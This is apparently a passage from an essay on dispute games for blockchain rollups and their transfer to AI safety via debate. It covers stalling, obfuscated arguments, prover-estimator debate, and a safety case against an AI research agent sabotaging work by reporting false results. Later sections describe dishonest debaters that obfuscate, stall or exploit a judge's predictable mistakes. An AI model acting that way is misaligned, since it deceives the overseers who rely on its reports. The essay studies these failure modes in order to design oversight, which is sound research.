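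If the two sides shared a limit of 14 days, Alice could wait for 13 of them and leave Bob one day to make all his moves. If each side has its own clock of seven days, Alice loses after waiting for seven, and Bob still has all of his time. With separate clocks, the side that caused the delay loses, and the referee doesn't have to decide whether a move was sincere.

Bob needs only a few hours for his moves, but his clock has to allow for censorship, meaning that Alice may be able to keep his moves off Ethereum for a while. The referee can't tell whether a silent player is stalling or blocked. Alvarez and colleagues assume that an attacker can block moves for a total time $C$ of about a week. If an honest player needs time $D$ to make every move, each clock must start with at least

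$$C + D.$$

Each player's clock holds one challenge period, so a dispute can last for two if Alice lets her own clock run out and uses censorship to run down Bob's.

Alice can cause a much longer delay with several accounts, because the original design let each account take part in only one dispute at a time. She backs a false result with one account and the correct result with nine others. If she can control the order of the disputes, the account backing the false result faces her other nine first, and each of them loses on purpose, as slowly as possible, before Bob gets a turn. With $N$ accounts the delay is roughly $2N$ challenge periods, so ten accounts could hold up withdrawals for about 20 weeks at a cost of ten deposits.

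Arbitrum admitted only participants on an approved list, which kept attackers out but also prevented an outsider who noticed a false result from challenging it. It could instead have run all the disputes at once, but every honest participant would then have had to place a deposit and play against every dishonest one.

### How BoLD counts time

BoLD (Bounded Liquidity Delay) replaced this design on Arbitrum's main network in February 2025, according to Arbitrum. Anyone can take part in it.

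1. Whoever posts a result also posts a short cryptographic fingerprint of every intermediate state of the computation. Each later halving has to match the fingerprint, so nobody can post the correct result and then defend it badly on purpose.
2. The referee keeps all the claims in one shared record. Identical claims count as one, and anyone may make the next move for a claim, whoever posted it.
3. Two claims are rivals if they agree about the computation up to some point and disagree about the stretch that follows. Players may halve a claim only if it has a rival.
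4. Every claim, including each half, has a timer that runs only while it has no rival.
5. The referee combines these timers, and the first original claim to reach a set total wins.

The total for a claim $v$ is

$$\beta(v) = \lambda(v) + \min_{w}\, \beta(w),$$

where $\lambda(v)$ is the time $v$ has spent without a rival and $w$ ranges over its two halves. If nobody has divided the claim, the second term is zero. The formula takes the smaller of the two halves' totals because a claim is correct only if both halves are. A single step that the referee has verified gets an infinite timer.

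Suppose a claim needs a total of seven days on its timer to win. Bob posts the correct claim on day 0 and Alice posts a rival on day 3, which stops his timer at three days. He divides his claim at once. If Alice does nothing, neither half has a rival, so by day 7 each half's timer has run for four days and Bob wins with 3 + 4 = 7.

If Alice divides her claim on day 5 instead, she creates a rival for one of Bob's halves and stops that half's timer at two days. Bob has still accumulated 3 + 2 = 5 days on that branch, and he divides the half to start two new timers. Alice's claim gains time on the disputed branch only when Bob is slow to answer.

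This puts a limit on the total delay. On any branch, either Bob's time is growing or he has a move to make. Making his moves takes him at most one challenge period, even with censorship, and he needs one more to reach the winning total. The dispute therefore ends within

$$2(C+D),$$

however many false claims Alice posts, because Bob can answer them all at the same time. Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD* adds a two-day grace period in which the network's Security Council can intervene. Without censorship, the dispute takes about one week.

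### Cheaper but slower

Bob needs enough money and computing power to answer every false claim at once. *Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024) reduces that burden by running a tournament. In the recommended version, each claim is matched against at most three others per round. A player has about eight hours to spare in each round instead of a week, but a player who runs out of time gets only a strike.

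An attacker who can block moves for a week in total can block at most 21 eight-hour periods. The referee eliminates a claim after 21 strikes because censorship alone could no longer explain them. It also pairs claims with similar numbers of strikes, so Alice can't easily sacrifice some accounts to protect others.

More false claims still lengthen the dispute, but only slowly. Without censorship, 16 claims take up to about 22 days to resolve and a million take about 35. Nehab and colleagues compare what the honest side would need to defeat an attacker who spends 3 million ether, Ethereum's currency. The table includes an earlier tournament design from Nehab and Teixeira's *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022).

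| Protocol | Initial deposit | Further spending | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoLD, with Arbitrum's three levels of detail | 3,600 ether | 461,539 ether | 1 week |
| Dave | 3 ether | 7 ether | 5 weeks |
| Earlier tournament, with one level of detail | 1 ether | 1 ether | 22 weeks |

The honest side gets this money back if it wins, but it needs to have the money upfront. The figures come from Dave's designers, who have an interest in Dave comparing well.

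### What deposits add

A clock limits how long one dispute can last, but it doesn't stop Alice from starting another. Deposits make each new dispute cost her money.

Arbitrum bases its deposit on the harm a delay would cause. In October 2024 its main network held about $3.4 billion that users might want to withdraw. If that money could have earned 5 per cent a year elsewhere, a one-week delay would have cost its owners about $3.27 million. Arbitrum recommends a deposit of 3,600 ether for posting a result, worth about $9.2 million at the prices it used, and further deposits of 555 and 79 ether when a dispute moves to finer levels of detail. With these amounts, attackers must spend $6.46 for every dollar that defenders spend.

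An attacker with more than 6.46 times the defenders' money could still exhaust their funds and get a false result accepted. Arbitrum considered a ratio of 1,000, but that would have required a deposit of a million ether.

Optimism, another network, requires a deposit for every move. The deposit rises from 0.08 ether at the start of a dispute to 60 ether at the deepest level, and a dispute that reaches that level requires about 691 ether in total from the two sides. Whoever successfully counters a claim receives its deposit, so Alice pays Bob for the false claims he refutes.

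Large deposits can exclude honest people too. Someone who spots a false result but doesn't have 3,600 ether can't post a rival claim alone. Arbitrum lets people contribute to a shared deposit through a program, so they don't have to trust one another. Nehab and colleagues still think the cost of BoLD shuts out independent participants. A shared deposit helps only if enough people notice the problem and contribute in time.

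### Testing the transfer to AI debate

If Bob has enough money and his clock allows for time lost to censorship, Alice can delay losing these games but can't win them. The referee can check the final step exactly, so it never has to decide by which side seems more likely to be right. The decision can also take a week or two. A human judge in an AI debate may have ten minutes and no step that they can check with certainty. *Refereed Learning* applies the referee idea to questions about machine-learning models and finds that the known delegation protocols don't seem to carry over directly.

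Giving each side its own clock, as in disputes over computations, would only partly prevent stalling in AI debate. AI systems write quickly, so developers would limit words instead of days. Suppose each debater has 600 words. If Alice repeats herself or pads her argument, she uses up only her own allowance. But she can also ask a 15-word question that takes Bob 100 words to answer. After six such questions, she has used 90 words and Bob has used all 600, so Bob would lose even though Alice was the one stalling.

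Halving avoids this problem because each move takes a similar amount of work and must narrow the dispute. A word allowance doesn't ensure this, so it needs a rule about what counts as an answer, such as the requirement to concede or challenge. Developers could also count Bob's answers against Alice's allowance, but they would have to cap the length of each answer so that Bob couldn't use up her words by rambling.

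In *The Game's Afoot*, an early description of Optimism's design, each side had 3.5 days on its clock. The current rules protect against late surprises. If a move would leave the opponent with too little time to respond, the referee tops up the opponent's clock to a guaranteed minimum. A debate could similarly grant one extra reply to any objection that first appears in the final turn. In the holiday debate, Bob could then answer Alice's passport objection. But if he were dishonest, he could use the extra reply to tell a lie that she couldn't answer. Optimism's game avoids this problem because it has a maximum depth, where the referee checks the disputed step.

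Debates could borrow the idea of strikes from Dave by giving each debater a small allowance for honest confusion, such as three requests for clarification. The number is harder to choose in a debate than in Dave. Nehab and colleagues calculate the number of strikes from an assumed limit on how long anyone can block Ethereum, and there is no comparable limit on how often an honest debater might misunderstand a statement.

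BoLD's method for handling rival claims together depends heavily on the exact check. A human judge who needs ten minutes per dispute would need 100 minutes for ten objections. Ten AI judges could hear them in parallel, but suppose each rules correctly 95 per cent of the time, their errors are independent, and one wrong ruling defeats Bob. He would then survive ten false objections only about 60 per cent of the time. Alice would gain by raising more of them, whereas in BoLD each extra false claim mainly costs her another deposit.

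Developers could replace deposits with points. Alice would stake a point on each objection and lose it to Bob if he refuted the objection, which keeps the game zero-sum. Nobody would be too poor to take part, but a debater who was only 40 per cent sure that an error was real would lose points on average by raising it at even stakes, even though the judge might want to hear it. Optimism refunds the deposit on a claim that nobody has contested, which makes sense when the other side had its own time to respond. But if the debaters shared a turn limit, the same rule would refund Alice's stake on an objection that Bob had no turn left to answer.

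All of these games also assume that Bob has run the computation himself and can see where Alice's results differ from his. In a debate over an argument he can't check this way, his clock would keep running while he searched for the flaw.

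## Arguments too large to refute

More time helps Bob only if he can find the flaw. In the thirty-step proof, he knew that step 17 was wrong, so Alice had to waste his turns to stop him from explaining it. Now suppose her proof has 1,000 steps. Bob is sure the conclusion is false because he has reached the opposite one by a method he trusts, but he can't tell which step is wrong, and neither can Alice. He still can't refute the proof even if she answers all his questions promptly and offers him a hundred extra turns.

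Alice's proof is an obfuscated argument. Commitments, clocks and deposits don't help against it, because they protect a refutation that the opponent already has.

Barnes and colleagues listed this problem separately from delay in their review of the weaknesses of their debate rules. They had encountered it in a physics debate about which of two pipes would squirt water further. Barnes was confident that without friction the distances had to be equal, since otherwise a perpetual-motion machine would be possible. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe would squirt further. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't say where. She was arguing both sides herself, so the honest debater did not fail for lack of skill.

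The OpenAI team later found that it could apparently build such arguments for every physics question it used. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* treats this as a sign that debate training may tend towards obfuscation in some settings.

### One flaw in 1,000 steps

Suppose that an expert who reads any single step of Alice's proof would be 99.9 per cent confident in it. If the errors are independent, the probability that the whole proof is correct is

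$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

But the errors may not be independent. If they all come from one shared assumption, the proof could be 99.9 per cent likely to be correct. If the proof contains exactly one error, equally likely to be in any step, each step still deserves 99.9 per cent confidence but the proof is certainly wrong. So a judge who knows only how believable each step is knows very little about whether the conclusion is correct.

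Alice can deliberately build an argument with exactly one error. To defend a false claim X, she picks a statement B that is as likely to be true as false and replaces X with two claims, "B implies X" and "if B implies X, then X is true". An implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so the first claim is false if B is true, and the second is false otherwise. Neither debater knows which claim is false. Alice can split each claim in the same way, and after ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, of which one is false.

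Recursion doesn't help Bob much here. Halving worked for the prime-counting dispute because he could work out which half contained the mistake. Now he has to guess at every level, and ten guesses lead him to the one false claim in about one of every 1,000 debates. He would need about 3,000 debates for a 95 per cent chance of finding it, so checking all 1,024 claims would be less work for the judge. Even if 16 of the claims were false, he would reach one of them in only 1.6 per cent of debates.

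Much of the theory of debate avoids this problem by assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, whose judge reads only a few bits of a long debate, list debaters with limited computing power as an open problem. Doubly-efficient debate doesn't need to assume that the honest debater has unlimited computing power, but the debaters have to write out the whole argument. For a large piece of software, this would mean documenting how and why every part of the code works.

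### What the judge should presume

Under the rules of Barnes and colleagues, an argument counts as correct if the opponent can't show a flaw in it, so Alice's 1,000-step proof would almost always count as correct. In a protocol from *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), the side making the claim similarly wins unless its cross-examiner stops the debate to dispute a step.

Buhl and colleagues write that an obfuscated argument lets a dishonest debater force a draw, while a forum version of the same paper, published by UK AISI (the British government's AI Security Institute), calls it a winning strategy. The outcome depends on whether the judge has another argument to consider. If only Alice's obfuscated argument is under debate, she wins. If Bob has also given an argument that nobody can refute, the judge has two contradictory arguments with no known flaw in either, which is closer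 to a draw. Either result is better for Alice than losing, so training would still reward obfuscation.

If the judge instead rejected any long argument that Bob doubts, Bob could defeat a correct 1,000-step proof by saying, "There is a mistake somewhere, but I don't know where." An honest Bob would say the same about a flawed proof, so the judge couldn't use this claim to tell whether a proof is correct.

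Checking a few steps barely helps the judge tell a correct proof from one with a single error. If the judge checks ten steps at random, the flawed proof still passes 99 per cent of the time.

Sometimes Bob can explain why he shouldn't be expected to find the flaw. Suppose the question is whether a very large number is prime, and the number is the product of two large primes. A standard test quickly shows both debaters that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors. Alice splits the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob can't say which range does. He may still persuade the judge that the test is reliable and that factors are hard to find, in which case his failure to name one means little. In the physics debates, the honest side often had no such explanation, or had only an intuition from solving many similar problems.

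In the debate about pipes, the judge could also have compared the Bernoulli argument with the simpler one about perpetual motion. Barnes and colleagues didn't want to rely on that comparison, because it requires the judge to weigh two large arguments, whereas debate is supposed to reduce the dispute to one small claim.

### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a different solution in 2025, called prover-estimator debate. Bob only has to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true, rather than say where the flaw is, and Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong. He is like a code reviewer who can't find the bug but has a reasonable idea of where bugs tend to be.

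In the version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that its authors revised in July 2026, a debate runs as follows.

1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice receives a small reward if a random draw using Bob's probability matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims that together settle it.
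3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including the chance that several are false at once.
4. Another random draw, from Bob's new probabilities, determines which subclaims count as true for this step, and so whether the claim does. Alice gains if the result differs from his earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 on it for a fixed number of rounds.
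6. A human judges the last subclaim directly. Alice gains or loses according to the difference between that judgement and Bob's probability, again depending on whether she named the right direction.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. The stakes also grow by a constant factor each round, so the human judgement at the end counts most.

Suppose Alice's 1,000-step argument for a false conclusion has one error in an unknown place. She divides the argument into ten parts, then divides one of those into ten smaller parts, and then divides one of those into ten single steps. Bob says at the start that the conclusion is certainly false. In the first round, he says that exactly one of the ten parts is flawed and that each is 90 per cent likely to be sound. He raises that probability to 99 per cent for each part in the second round and 99.9 per cent for each step in the third.

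These estimates are consistent with one another, so on average Alice gains nothing from steps 2 to 4. In the final round she might say that 99.9 per cent is too low. She gains 0.001 if the step is sound, which happens 999 times in 1,000, and loses 0.999 if it is the flawed one. Her average gain is therefore

$$0.999 \times 0.001 - 0.001 \times 0.999 = 0.$$

She could do better only if she knew something Bob didn't about where the flaw is. Obfuscation doesn't help her, because not knowing where the flaw is now hurts her too.

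An honest Alice must be able to beat a Bob who gives false estimates. Bob might say that a true claim is probably false. If he then estimates its subclaims accurately, his new probabilities conflict with his earlier ones, and Alice earns a reward for pointing this out. If he underestimates the subclaims too, she keeps choosing the one he estimates worst until the human judge decides one. Because the stakes grow, she gains more when he is caught than she lost earlier.

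### The theorem

Let $d$ be the number of times the debaters split a claim, and let $\rho$ measure how sensitive each claim is to errors in its subclaims. The main theorem has two parts. If an honest Alice can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable enough, then against any Bob her average payoff is at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}}.$$

And for every strategy that Alice might use, honest or not, there is a Bob who holds her average payoff to at most

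$$\frac{P(\text{Alice answers correctly})}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more computing power. With $\rho = 4$ and three splits, the honest payoff is 1/256, or about 0.0039. If Alice answers correctly only half the time, she earns at most about 0.002 plus the margin. The developers can therefore tell from her average payoff whether training has worked.

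This guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge may still reward a wrong answer in a particular debate. It also assumes that Bob adapts to Alice's strategy. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* therefore recommends giving Bob several training updates for each one Alice receives, so that she faces an opponent who has learned to answer her current arguments.

In the theorem's terms, Bob needs only moderately more computing power than Alice, but the constants are large. The upper bound on his work grows eightfold with each extra subclaim per round, so ten subclaims contribute a factor of about a billion. Bob may need far less in practice. More seriously, the proof constructs Bob's estimates by repeatedly correcting them against the right answers, which nobody has during a real debate, so it shows that a suitable Bob exists but not that training would find him.

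### Stable and delicate arguments

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts create only limited doubt about its conclusion. More precisely, if each subclaim has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong, then

$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\epsilon$$

however the errors are related. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, the claim that most of them do has $\rho = 4$. A 1 per cent doubt about each study therefore creates at most a 4 per cent doubt about the majority.

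A 1,000-step proof holds only if every step is right. Even if each step is only 0.1 per cent likely to be wrong, the conclusion can be certain to be false. So $\rho$ is 1,000 if the judge considers all the steps together, or 10 in each round if Alice splits the proof into tenths.

Suppose the proof is correct but the developers have set the stakes for $\rho = 4$. Bob can give the same estimates he would give if the proof had one hidden error. Each estimate is only slightly too low, and they are all consistent with one another, so Alice gains nothing until the final human judgement, which gives her 0.001.

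| Alice's position | Her average payoff with $\rho = 4$ and three splits |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, stable argument | At least 0.0039 |
| Correct answer, 1,000 steps that must all hold, Bob pretends there is one error | 0.001 |
| Wrong answer, one hidden error in 1,000 steps, Bob estimates as above | 0 |

Under the theorem, a debater who was right only about a quarter of the time could also receive a payoff of 0.001, so the developers can't treat that payoff as evidence that Alice is right. They could set $\rho$ to 10, but they would then need on the order of 1,000 debates to get a useful training signal, which would take about as much effort as checking the whole proof.

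So prover-estimator debate still rejects some sound arguments, but not just because they are long. Alice can make a long argument with a lot of independent support. In the software example, she could include enough overlapping tests that the code would probably still work as intended even if Bob doubted several of them. She needs only one stable argument, even if every other argument for her case is delicate.

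The requirement excludes many mathematical proofs, narrow majorities, and chains of reasoning with no spare evidence. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and use estimates only for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. This seems sensible where the two kinds are easy to separate. It would not help with a long legal or historical argument in which every link is necessary and none can be formalised.

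### Sampling instead of estimating

In October 2026, Li and colleagues, all four of whom also worked on the revised version of prover-estimator debate, replaced Bob's estimates with random sampling. Their rule against overly delicate arguments lets Bob pick subclaims by how much the conclusion depends on them, without knowing how likely each is to be false.

This handles the same class of arguments and gives a stronger guarantee. The guarantee holds for each question, not just on average, and each debater's honest strategy works whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, the right strategy for Bob may depend on Alice's in a complicated way, which makes training harder.

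Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if the only way to use human judgement is to ask people questions and read their answers. If an argument has 1,000 steps that each need a separate human judgement, checking all of it takes 1,000 judgements. The judge and an honest Bob together still need at least 900 to be right at least 95 per cent of the time, whether the argument is sound or has a hidden error. This holds even if Bob can see the whole argument and question Alice as much as he likes.

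Bob might get around this result by exploiting the limits on what Alice can compute, or researchers might find a way to use more than people's answers. In other areas of complexity theory, a checker can do much more if it has access to the program behind the answers, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do this with human judgement. Alice can also look for a more robust argument for the same conclusion. If she has none, better debate rules probably won't make her argument easy to check.

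Both papers are theoretical, so neither shows how often the arguments of real language models would be stable.

### What the safety case needs

Buhl and colleagues wrote their safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The main danger they consider is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. Debate training is supposed to keep the agent's error rate low enough to prevent this.

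To argue that debate rewards correct answers, they compare it with an imaginary procedure that explores every possible argument and counterargument and has a judge rule on each line of debate. The procedure would be far too large to run, but they hope that a debate along one line would usually reach the same answer. Obfuscated arguments can make the answers differ, because the full procedure would eventually find the one bad step in 1,000, while a single debate would almost certainly miss it. They therefore rely on the key assumption that the debate rules prevent obfuscation, and ask for a proof that they do.

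Prover-estimator debate was still unpublished when the paper was written. The theorem now supplies part of that proof, but only for stable arguments. The first published version of the theorem incorrectly defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the others. The corrected definition uses the probability of each subclaim separately.

Buhl and colleagues had no evidence that the questions their agent would face have stable arguments, and left that part of the safety case blank. They say instability should make debate less useful rather than less safe, because debate returns no answer when an argument is too unstable. That is reassuring as long as the company accepts having no answer. But a claim that an experiment's code has no serious bugs may depend on thousands of details, and if debate can't settle such claims, the company will be tempted to use the agent's work anyway.

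Preventing obfuscation this way also has a drawback. Alice could define a term one way in one subclaim and another way in the next, so that each subclaim looks true but together they don't support her conclusion. Cross-examination is meant to catch this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it. Buhl and colleagues hope that a later protocol will combine the two.

### Could Alice still stall?

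Neither *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* nor Li and colleagues discuss stalling, but the rules of prover-estimator debate seem to rule out its simplest forms. The number of rounds is fixed. In each round, Alice has to split the claim and choose a subclaim, and Bob has to give probabilities, so neither can use a turn to ask for a definition or repeat a point. The debate also can't end with a refutation half finished, because Bob never has to give one.

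Alice might still waste a round by splitting a claim badly. She could divide it into nine trivial subclaims and one that restates the original in different words, then choose the restatement. If she did this at every split in a three-split debate, the human would end up judging the original question. The theorem excludes this by assuming that the last subclaim is always simple enough for a person to judge correctly, but in an ordinary argument someone would have to enforce that.

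The growing stakes make this last judgement especially important. With $\rho = 4$ and three splits, an honest Alice is sure of only about 0.0039, while the final judgement can be worth up to 1. Suppose she leaves the judge a question that is too hard and can predict the judge's mistakes slightly better than Bob can. If his estimate of the verdict is off by one percentage point in a direction she knows, she gains 0.01, more than twice what honesty guarantees. Bob could learn to predict the same mistakes, but the debate would then reward both debaters for knowing the judge's weaknesses.
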